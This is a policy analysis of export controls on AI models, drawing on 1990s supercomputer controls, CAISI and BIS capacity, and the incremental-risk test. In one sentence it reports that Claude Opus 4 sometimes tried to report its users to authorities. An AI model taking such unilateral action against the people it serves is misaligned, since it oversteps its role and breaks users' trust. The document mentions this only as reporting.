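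The Defense Department objected that the study was one of many sources and that the department had "considered" the risks in 1995. GAO examined the four sources that officials named and found no analysis of what particular countries could do with the computers.

Commerce defined the baseline better than GAO did, although GAO had better evidence. An American computer bought from a reseller is as useful to a weapons laboratory as a Japanese one, so a count of foreign manufacturers understates the baseline. But Commerce could not say how many American computers had leaked, who had them or what it would cost to stop more from leaking. Like those computers, GPT-5.5 is American but belongs in the baseline of any adversary that can get an account.

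The administration raised the thresholds again in July 1999. GAO then reported that it could not assess the justification for the increase because neither the law nor the regulations defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". When Anthropic used "widely available" in June 2026 to describe the capability in Amazon's report, the term still had no agreed definition.

### What carries over to AI models

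Officials who controlled computer exports could never settle for long what an adversary could already do, and that baseline moves faster for AI. Suppose officials measure it every January, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by six to eight months. Chinese developers would match January's best American models by September at the latest. With an annual review, which Goodman and colleagues wanted for computers, the government would enforce an obsolete control for at least a third of the year.

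Linking weaker computers also raised the baseline in the 1990s. Five of the Pentium II computers had a combined rating of 2,042 Mtops, slightly above the limit for military users in China. But exchanging data slows linked computers down, so they are much more useful for problems that divide into separate parts than for others. Combining AI models can also help, as Lebovic's test of two Chinese models showed. In both cases, the gain depends on the task and can't be predicted by adding up ratings.

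A buyer could also import a computer below the threshold and add processors later without the manufacturer's knowledge. GAO asked for examples of such illegal upgrades, but agencies had no evidence of any. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) proposed judging each machine by the highest performance it could reach after upgrades. For an AI model, this would mean testing it with the best software, further training and computing budget that the adversary could plausibly supply.

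In 1995, the government relied on outside experts for much of its technical analysis, and those experts relied on manufacturers for much of their data. They knew the computer market well but had little information about what hostile countries were doing. This mattered more than any lack of skill in measuring computers. CAISI's public reports on Chinese models also lack this kind of information.

Export controls can raise the baseline. India got a Cray supercomputer in 1986 for weather forecasting, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Goodman and colleagues report that these restrictions and the high price of foreign machines led Indian institutes to build their own from commercially available processors. By 1992 they had one they could sell abroad, including to Russia. The American arms control agency told GAO that the United States had also helped create foreign availability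 by exporting computers and parts. Chinese developers may likewise have improved their models through distillation.

Other features of the computer controls have no equivalent for AI. GAO reported that American companies shipped 77 powerful computers to China and 28 to Russia between January 1996 and September 1997. Such a count helps officials judge whether a country has enough machines for its military needs, but it doesn't help with an open-weight model, which anyone can copy. The researchers also assumed that a new computer could take up to two years to become impossible to track, whereas copies of an open-weight model can spread within hours of publication.

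A computer's specifications were public, so anyone could calculate its speed in Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). AI developers often don't publish even the number of operations they used to train a model.

Closed models are easier to control than computers in one respect. If the host government allowed it, American officials could visit a computer after its sale to check that it was still where it should be. But they could not tell what it was calculating, partly because they had no training in computers, and Commerce had stopped reviewing the machines' logs. Nobody could shut off the 17 computers in the Russian laboratory. Anthropic, by contrast, can monitor how people use Fable 5, and it shut the model off worldwide within hours of Lutnick's letter.

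## Staff, money and access to information

The Commerce Department's foreign availability reviews were slow in the 1980s partly because the department had too few analysts. For an AI model today, CAISI and BIS would do most of the work. CAISI would test the model, and BIS would judge the foreign supply.

### CAISI's budget and Britain's

Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Egan, Michaels and Withers write in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a Center for a New American Security study, that the 2024 amount may have been closer to $6 million. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their computer systems.

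The loan explains most of the disagreement about how CAISI compares with UK AISI. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Egan and colleagues put UK AISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. The AP probably rounded down or used a slightly lower figure for UK AISI.

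The lower American figure better reflects the money CAISI can count on. Agencies usually have to repay the fund in full within five years. By November 2025 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had received almost 60% of the loan and repaid 20%, but Egan and colleagues could not tell which account the repayments came from. If they come out of CAISI's own appropriation, the loan only lets CAISI spend some of its future funding early.

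Transformer says UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, but gives neither number. Egan and colleagues estimate that a specialist on a salary of $190,000 costs the government about $342,000 a year with benefits and overheads. At that price, $10 million pays for 29 people and leaves nothing for computers or contractors. CAISI's salaries are lower, so it can probably afford a few more. The highest salary in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluation was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a job on its own evaluation team. The skills needed to test models are also useful for training them, so CAISI competes with developers for the same people.

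The comparison with Britain leaves out other agencies that test models. CAISI's $10 million presumably doesn't fund the NSA's classified cyber tests, for instance. But Britain also has the NCSC and GCHQ, and UK AISI's budget pays for things CAISI has not shown publicly, such as simulated networks that take months to build.

### Leadership, publication and reporting lines

CAISI has had three heads since April. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer links partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. Arvind Raman, the director of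 NIST, has also run CAISI since then. In early November the AP reported that CAISI still had no permanent director.

In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing assessments. The ban was not absolute, because CAISI published the two reports on Chinese models in July, but Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish the results "as appropriate".

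That omission matters to companies choosing a model, but it hardly affects an estimate of what an adversary can do. It is more serious that no capability report on a Chinese model appears to have been published since July, because outsiders can no longer see whether the official baseline includes the newest models. Senator Budd's office warned in June that halting publication would also deprive other researchers of the findings. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with CAISI publishing what it could.

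By mid-October CAISI had its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On October 12, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. The informal reporting arrangement that two former officials described to the AP in November may be part of the same plan.

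A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the decisions. Doing so would address what went wrong in June, when CAISI had little part in the decision on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The AP also reported an argument that the move could bring CAISI more money. Critics of the move fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Officials could also alter findings against the industry's interests, since the offices of Kratsios and Cairncross asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The same people would be asking for delays and supervising the testers whose results might show that a delay was unnecessary.

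### Staff and expertise at BIS

BIS is much larger than CAISI. GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million, and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes the rules and decides on licences, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Most of the growth went to enforcement and to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains.

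GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce. BIS last made one in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in its budget requests after a year. In 2025, nobody at BIS could tell the auditors whether anyone had used it since, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

Many more staff have left since. In March 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* reported that BIS was short of licensing officers and that senior officials had left, including Matt Borman, a longtime expert on the dual-use rules. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reported that by April 2026 BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19%. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and several engineers, and ten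 of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands. The office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff left.

A person familiar with BIS gave Bloomberg a different account, saying that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to have 100 additional staff by July. Congress had raised the BIS budget by $44 million for 2026, and BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The requested increase is more than 21 times CAISI's annual appropriation. It would more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers, who would help to prove that a company broke a rule. That is a different job from assessing whether a Chinese product makes the rule pointless.

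Losing the people who dealt with allies particularly hinders judgments about foreign supply, because allied countries can be the other suppliers, as they were for peptide machines. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in a letter of July 29, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), whether BIS was still sending people to the Wassenaar Arrangement and whether it had restricted its employees' talks with trading partners. No answer appears to be public.

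BIS also has trouble sharing information with the other departments that review licence applications. GAO found that officials at the Defense, Energy and State Departments could not readily access all the relevant information, which BIS keeps in several classified and unclassified systems. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to improve their access.

Some of the thinking behind export controls now happens outside BIS. BIS says the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Treasury may have had good people for the job. But when other parts of government write the rules, counting the specialists at BIS doesn't show who would work on the next control, or whether that person would know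 anything about foreign models.

### What developers hand over

CAISI has better access to American models than one might expect from its budget. When it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, which are needed to answer the first of the five questions.

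Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. A weapons scientist may need such a facility to judge a model's answer, because the correct answer can be secret.

However, the agreements are voluntary, and honest disclosure can hurt a developer. Egan and colleagues report that one developer received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. They also note that Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report its users to the authorities, although other companies' models turned out to behave similarly. The June order probably gave developers more reason not to cooperate, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable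 5's safeguards before launch.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allowed the President to order assessments of an industry and subpoena companies for information. President Biden used this power to require reports on advanced models, and President Trump ended the requirement. The authority lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by that November, when Egan and colleagues published their study.

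CAISI's announcement covers access to models but does not mention records of who uses them. Officials would need those records to answer the last of the five questions. A developer could count the accounts it suspects of links to a foreign intelligence service and estimate how many it misses, but no public agreement requires it to share the results.

### What intelligence could add

The agreements also give CAISI no information about models that foreign developers have not released. Intelligence agencies might learn that a Chinese laboratory has such a model, which units use it, and how many chips those units have to run it on. Even a few leaked test scores would help show whether the public models understate the baseline. But an agency would need access to the model to run its own tests.

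The NSA is well placed to combine both kinds of evidence because it collects foreign communications and runs the classified cyber tests. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy, so intelligence on foreign models can now reach policymakers more directly. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used that intelligence to compare an American model with a private Chinese one.

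Intelligence about foreign technology can also have a wide margin of error. One public example is the Commerce Department's estimate of how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei could make in 2025. Chips affect how quickly Chinese developers can train better models and how many copies an intelligence service can run at once. They should be easier to count than private models because they come from a few large factories.

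On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Other estimates were much higher.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips in 2025 | 200,000 or fewer |
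| Wall Street Journal | deliveries of two Ascend models in 2025 | more than 800,000 |
| Nvidia | Huawei's sales of AI chips in 2025 | 1 million |

TrendForce repeats the Journal's figure. Nvidia gave its estimate to the government in a report seen by The Wire China. The highest figure is five times Kessler's.

None of the three figures is a count of finished chips, and two of the sources had something to gain. The Commerce Department could cite a low number as evidence that its controls were working, while a high number helped Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China and can argue that Chinese buyers will otherwise go to Huawei.

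Part of the gap may come from a stockpile. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei relied in 2024 and 2025 on stockpiled chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and would have produced far fewer Ascends without them. Kessler spoke of production capacity, so he may have counted only what Chinese factories could make from scratch. If so, the figure he gave Congress could have been right for the factories but far too low for the chips Chinese companies could use, since stockpiled chips train models as well as new ones do.

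The officials also used inconsistent definitions. TrendForce reports that Lutnick used about the same number, 200,000, for all of China's advanced chips, including those in smartphones, while Kessler had applied it only to Huawei's AI chips.

Kessler's broader point may still hold. He warned Congress against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that Huawei's chips were nowhere near as good as Nvidia's and that it could not make nearly enough of them. Even with a million weaker chips, China can still be short. But an official who used 200,000 instead of the correct 800,000 to estimate how long an American model's lead would last could easily have overestimated it.

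### Evaluations and release dates

In the summer of 2026, frontier models came out faster than CAISI could fully test them one at a time. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. The launches were about 12 days apart on average. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 after 22 days and published its report nine days later. At that pace, it would have to evaluate about two models at once to keep up with these four companies.

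CAISI's own count is consistent with this. It reported 40 evaluations between its founding in November 2023 and May 2026, or about one every 23 days. The recent pace is probably higher, since the centre needed time to hire people and sign agreements. An "evaluation" could also be anything from a quick check to a month's work.

Testers can go faster if they accept a narrower answer, as they did with Kimi K3. Old results also save time, because officials can run the same tests on a new model and compare its scores with those of its predecessors at once. When the best models solve every task, someone has to build a harder test, which can take months. An agency that waits for a crisis to start building one may be too late, however quickly it can run the test.

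Lutnick took less than a day to impose the June order, but restoring access for particular customers through ordinary licensing would have taken much longer. BIS took 62 days on average to process a licence application in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is about half of a four-month lead, so a hospital abroad that applied for a licence to use a controlled model might get it when adversaries were already close to having an equivalent.

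Warren compared the 62 days with an average of 38 in 2023 and blamed the current leadership. BIS's figures only partly support her, because the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before Trump returned to office. BIS said that 62 days was well within the legal limit of 90, and that a 43-day government shutdown had slowed reviews.

The average leaves out applications that BIS has not yet processed, though. Respondents to the survey in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) described licences pending for one to two years, and only 30% thought BIS kept to its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, which notes that its sample leaned toward semiconductors, also found that exporters reported waits far above the official average. Both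 groups probably have harder cases than the typical exporter, but an application to send a frontier model abroad would be a hard case too.

The leadership's wish to decide everything itself may be one cause of delay. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and block nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors had rarely dealt with individual applications. The person who defended BIS to Bloomberg agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog.

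### Authority or capacity

Transformer argues that CAISI has the right expertise but too little power. It has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). But no law obliges a developer or another agency to act on its findings. The June order is consistent with this view.

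BIS is a comparable case. Warren cites a Reuters report that the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, although officials had flagged them as security risks. If the report is right, hiring more analysts would not have changed the outcome.

Others think the agencies are too small. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and that people able to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that the cuts at BIS reduce its ability to process licences, write rules and foresee their side effects.

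Both sides are right about part of the work. CAISI seems able to find out what a new American model can do, and the problem there is getting officials to use the results. Work on what an adversary could do without the model is much less advanced. More authority wouldn't fix that, and it could do harm if officials treated an incomplete comparison as settled.

More money would not automatically fix it either. Egan and colleagues propose a budget of $59.2 million and a staff of 100 for CAISI, including ten cyber experts, ten biologists and ten people to monitor Chinese Communist Party influence in models, but only five to monitor "international adversarial risks". Those five would be the closest thing to a team for assessing the baseline of what adversaries can already do. Computing would get $5 million, which is plausible given that UK AISI's long network attacks cost at most a few hundred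 dollars each. Nearly all the rest would go to people, contracts and grants.

### Bills in Congress

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. It appears to be the one that Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

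At the committee's session on the bill, Obernolte tried to raise the amount to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that kept the committee from going above a $20 million ceiling set by the members who control spending. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum.

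The $100 million figure also appears in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations that audit AI models. Most Democrats objected to a provision overriding state laws, and Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the bill when Transformer wrote about it in the summer. They have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

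A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI or change its duties, and according to Transformer, the stability could help it recruit. Even with $20 million, CAISI would have less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. Neither Transformer nor FedScoop mentions a provision requiring BIS to consult CAISI before sending an is-informed letter.

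H.R. 9363 seems to have had no formal action since the committee vote in June. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

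## Whether incremental risk is the right test

Even if Congress gave CAISI and BIS all the staff they wanted, officials would still have to decide whether to compare a model with its alternatives. People who favour the comparison mostly worry about pointless controls, while those who prefer a capability-based trigger worry about controls that come too late.

### The case for comparing

Hoefer writes that if adversaries can already get a capability elsewhere, restricting one more source of it imposes real costs on American firms and their allies and does little to stop a determined adversary. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the same argument about models' answers. It says that if American companies had to cripple their models while DeepSeek and Moonshot faced no comparable rules, they would lose business and national security would not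 improve. The article therefore recommends that the government consider comparable foreign models before deciding that an American one is a threat.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe two more harms. The first is to American laboratories, where up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born, so a ban on foreign nationals shuts many engineers out of their own product. (It shuts out less than 70% of the staff, because many of the foreign-born are citizens or permanent residents, and export rules treat permanent residents like citizens.) The second is lost trust. When Washington shows that access to a model can end suddenly, they argue, foreign governments and businesses learn not to depend on American AI and turn to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

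### Whether customers turned away

Graylin and Rosenwasser point to three releases soon after the June order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They also cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

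The releases are weak evidence. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three as responses to the order, but they date GLM-5.2 to the day after it, which is too soon for the model to have been trained in response. CAISI dates the release to June 16, which would also have left too little time. The order may have affected when the models were released and how they were advertised. Sakana's slogan shows that one competitor thought buyers were worried about export controls, but not how many buyers were.

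The June order probably didn't cause the 61% OpenRouter figure, because Aigazine reported the same figure with a usage chart that runs from late 2025 into early 2026. The Chinese share was also rising well before the order. It reached nearly 30% in 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Graylin and Rosenwasser use the 61% figure mainly to argue against three years of chip controls, which they think pushed Chinese developers to build cheap models and give them away. The controls may have contributed to the rise, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

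Price is a simpler explanation. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out. Dataconomy quoted OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying that Chinese models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". An American firm that runs thousands of automated tasks has an obvious reason to save money, and before June it had little reason to fear that an export control would cut it off. Such tasks also use a lot of text, so the Chinese models' share of traffic overstates their share of customers.

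OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It processes about three trillion tokens a day, one trillion of them with Chinese models, while China as a whole processes 140 trillion, according to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*. On those numbers, Chinese models had about a third of OpenRouter's total traffic. The 61% figure is higher because it counts only the top models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser don't compare foreign and American customers' use of American models before and after June 12, which would be necessary to show that the order drove customers away. Their worry about trust is still plausible, but it would apply equally to a control on a model that really was unique, because a foreign hospital that loses its software overnight is no better off if the software had no equal. If they are right, that is a reason to have few controls and to make them predictable.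 The incremental-risk test should produce fewer controls, but companies can predict controls more easily when they depend on a published capability threshold than when they depend on an official's opinion of the world market.

### The case for acting on capability alone

Hoefer thinks critics underrate the other side's main argument, that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". A government that waits for proof that a model adds to what its adversaries can already do may get that proof after they have the model.

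This is clearly true of open weights. A developer can cut off access to a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but it can't take back an exploit the model has already written or answers someone has already used to train a copy.

Agencies also need to know less about the world to apply the capability-based trigger, which matters because the public record shows no official work on what adversaries already had before the June order. Hoefer expects agencies to favour the trigger because it is convenient, whether or not it is the right test.

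A test that ignored what adversaries can already get would cover more models. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute questioned models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model gave information in at least one category that US arms-export rules would probably control. The institute asked plain questions without jailbreaks, though it did not build anything to check the answers. If producing such information were enough to trigger restrictions, officials would have to restrict every model tested, including any whose answers were no better than a free Chinese model's.

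The trigger does not entirely avoid the comparison either, because officials have to know the baseline to set a sensible threshold and keep it up to date.

### Two errors and a temporary control

Failing to control a model that adds a great deal to what an adversary can do is often a permanent error. If officials instead control a model that adds little, they can correct the error by withdrawing the control, although some customers may not come back and defenders may have missed flaws in the meantime.

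Suppose a new closed model will be ahead of its rivals for 20 weeks. If it adds materially to what adversaries can do, it will cause $100 million of harm each week they can use it. A control would prevent all this harm but cost customers and defenders $20 million a week. Tests that would settle whether the model adds materially to what adversaries can do take three weeks. The table gives the expected cost of each policy in millions of dollars, for two estimates of the chance that it does. All the figures are invented.

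| Policy | 25% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never control the model | 500 | 200 |
| Control it for all 20 weeks | 400 | 400 |
| Leave it on sale during the tests, then control it if necessary | 160 | 64 |
| Control it during the tests, then release it if possible | 145 | 94 |

For example, a control that costs 20 a week costs 3 × 20 = 60 during the three weeks of tests. If there is a 25% chance that it has to continue for the other 17 weeks, the expected further cost is 0.25 × 17 × 20 = 85, so the total expected cost is 145.

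The last two policies differ only in the first three weeks. The temporary control is the better one if

p × h > c

where p is the chance that the model adds materially, h the weekly harm if it does, and c the weekly cost of the control. In the example, the two policies cost the same at p = 20%.

An open-weight model released before the tests are finished stays available permanently. If officials could delay publication at the same cost of $20 million a week, doing so would be worthwhile at any chance above about 4%. If a control on the closed model blocked only half of the adversary's use, the break-even chance would rise from 20% to 40%.

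Officials don't have these numbers, and h may consist mostly of a small chance of an enormous disaster. But the inequality does show what they need before they impose a temporary control. They need specific evidence that the model may add a lot, because p stays low if they have only a vague suspicion. They also need tests that are ready to run and whose results could change their minds. Otherwise the control will last as long as the lead does. The June order was defensible by this standard on its first day. It became harder to defend afterwards because, on Sacks's account, the condition for lifting it was that the jailbreak be repaired, so no test of rival models would have ended it.

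### The moving baseline

Comparing each model with the best one available can also miss a large increase in risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose "material" means a success rate at least ten percentage points above that of the best available model. The invented hacking group succeeds in 40% of its attempts with its first model, and each of the next six releases adds five points. Officials clear all six because none is ten points better than the one before. By the sixth release, the success rate is 70%, so a group that attempts 20 intrusions a month succeeds 14 times instead of eight.

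This objection holds only to the extent that the government could have prevented the rise. If Chinese developers would have published equally good models on the same dates, controls on the six American models would have prevented nothing, and officials were right to clear them. If the Chinese models got to 70% only by learning from the earlier American ones, the officials' decisions together gave the group all 30 points. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and officials will not find out where by testing one release at a time.

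Officials could repair the test in several ways, with different results for the same six releases.

| Rule | Releases controlled |
|---|---|
| At least 10 points above the best available model | none |
| At least 10 points above the best model on a fixed date | second to sixth |
| No more than 15 points added in total during a year | fourth to sixth |
| No model above 65% | sixth |

Setting the baseline at a fixed date stops it from drifting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does this for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold concerns a model that could replace a world-leading specialist whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But nearly every new model will eventually exceed a fixed baseline, including American models that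 are weaker than free Chinese ones, and the rule then becomes a capability-based trigger.

A cumulative limit deals with the objection most directly. But the risk added by the first three releases would count against the company making the fourth, so every developer would have a reason to release early. Officials would also have to decide how much of each increase came from releases they could have stopped.

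The simplest fix is an absolute ceiling, which suits mass-casualty weapons because the total risk matters more than who added the last increment. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Amodei endorsed something similar in June: binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. But once a foreign open-weight model passes the ceiling, American controls no longer keep the capability from anyone. The United States would then need better defences or an agreement with the other government.

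Governments would probably do best to set a fixed limit for the few most dangerous capabilities and judge all others by how much they add to what an adversary can already do. Once a year, they would check how far that baseline has risen.

### How developers compare themselves with rivals

AI companies face a similar problem when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Both companies whose frameworks are discussed here let a competitor's conduct affect their own safeguards.

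Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because it thought a company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, it may argue that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on this argument, it has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how this affected its decision. It also has to explain the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

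The policy also requires Anthropic to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggests that a model might add little because other developers' models are worse.

An appendix makes some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed those safeguards. Neither commitment applies if any competitor with such a model has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

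GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reported a "rather negative" first reaction to the February rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but stressed that the company was not lowering any existing protections. In an earlier post, thezvi wrote more harshly that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he appreciated its honesty.

The appendix may soon matter. A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models, though it did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had crossed it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). What the commitments require therefore depends largely on Anthropic's own estimate of how quickly its rivals are progressing. On November 30 Anthropic announced a pause in the general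 release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is unclear whether the appendix influenced that decision. The policy may change again, since Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*).

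In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

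The clause comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version. Meanwhile, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

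If two companies each have a clause like this, each can cite the other to justify weakening its safeguards, and both can weaken them step by step, just as the baseline rises in the example of the six releases. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. Governments could still borrow Anthropic's procedure. They could require officials who clear a model mainly because other models are just as dangerous to state how large the total danger is and get a more senior official's approval.

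### Making the test workable

Hoefer wants a published standard that sets which test results lead to which restrictions. For example, the rule could require a licence for 30 days if a model beats the best downloadable one by ten points on several networks, with at least 30 attempts on each. This would mainly save time, because officials would settle what counts as "material" before a crisis. It would not give them new data about adversaries, and they would lose some discretion. Developers could also tune a model to score just below the line, though officials could limit this by publishing the margin and keeping the test tasks secret.

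A standing baseline would supply much of the missing data. CAISI would run the same tests on every important Chinese release and keep the results ready to compare with a new American model's. If the best downloadable models gain 2.5 points a month, a baseline that CAISI updates every quarter can be 7.5 points too low by the time anyone uses it, which is most of a ten-point margin. With monthly updates, the error is at most 2.5 points.

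At the price Egan and colleagues estimate, ten specialists for this work would cost about $3.4 million a year, or a third of CAISI's regular appropriation. Computing would add little, since 50 full-length attempts with GLM-5.2 on UK AISI's simulated network would cost about $2,300. The intelligence agencies would still have to add a secret supplement on adversaries' private tools.

Controls that expire would limit the damage when officials have to act before they have the evidence. Commerce could restrict a model for 30 days and renew the control only with a written finding on what adversaries already have. In 1988 both houses of Congress passed a similar default for exporters who claimed foreign availability. But officials might renew the control routinely. And because BIS takes 62 days on average to decide a licence application, a 30-day control would usually end before an applicant such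 as a foreign hospital got an answer. The order would therefore have to exempt trusted users.

Outside technical panels would add expertise and catch some mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists compares Liu's proposal for independent assessors with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, outside assessors check a product and agencies make the final decision.

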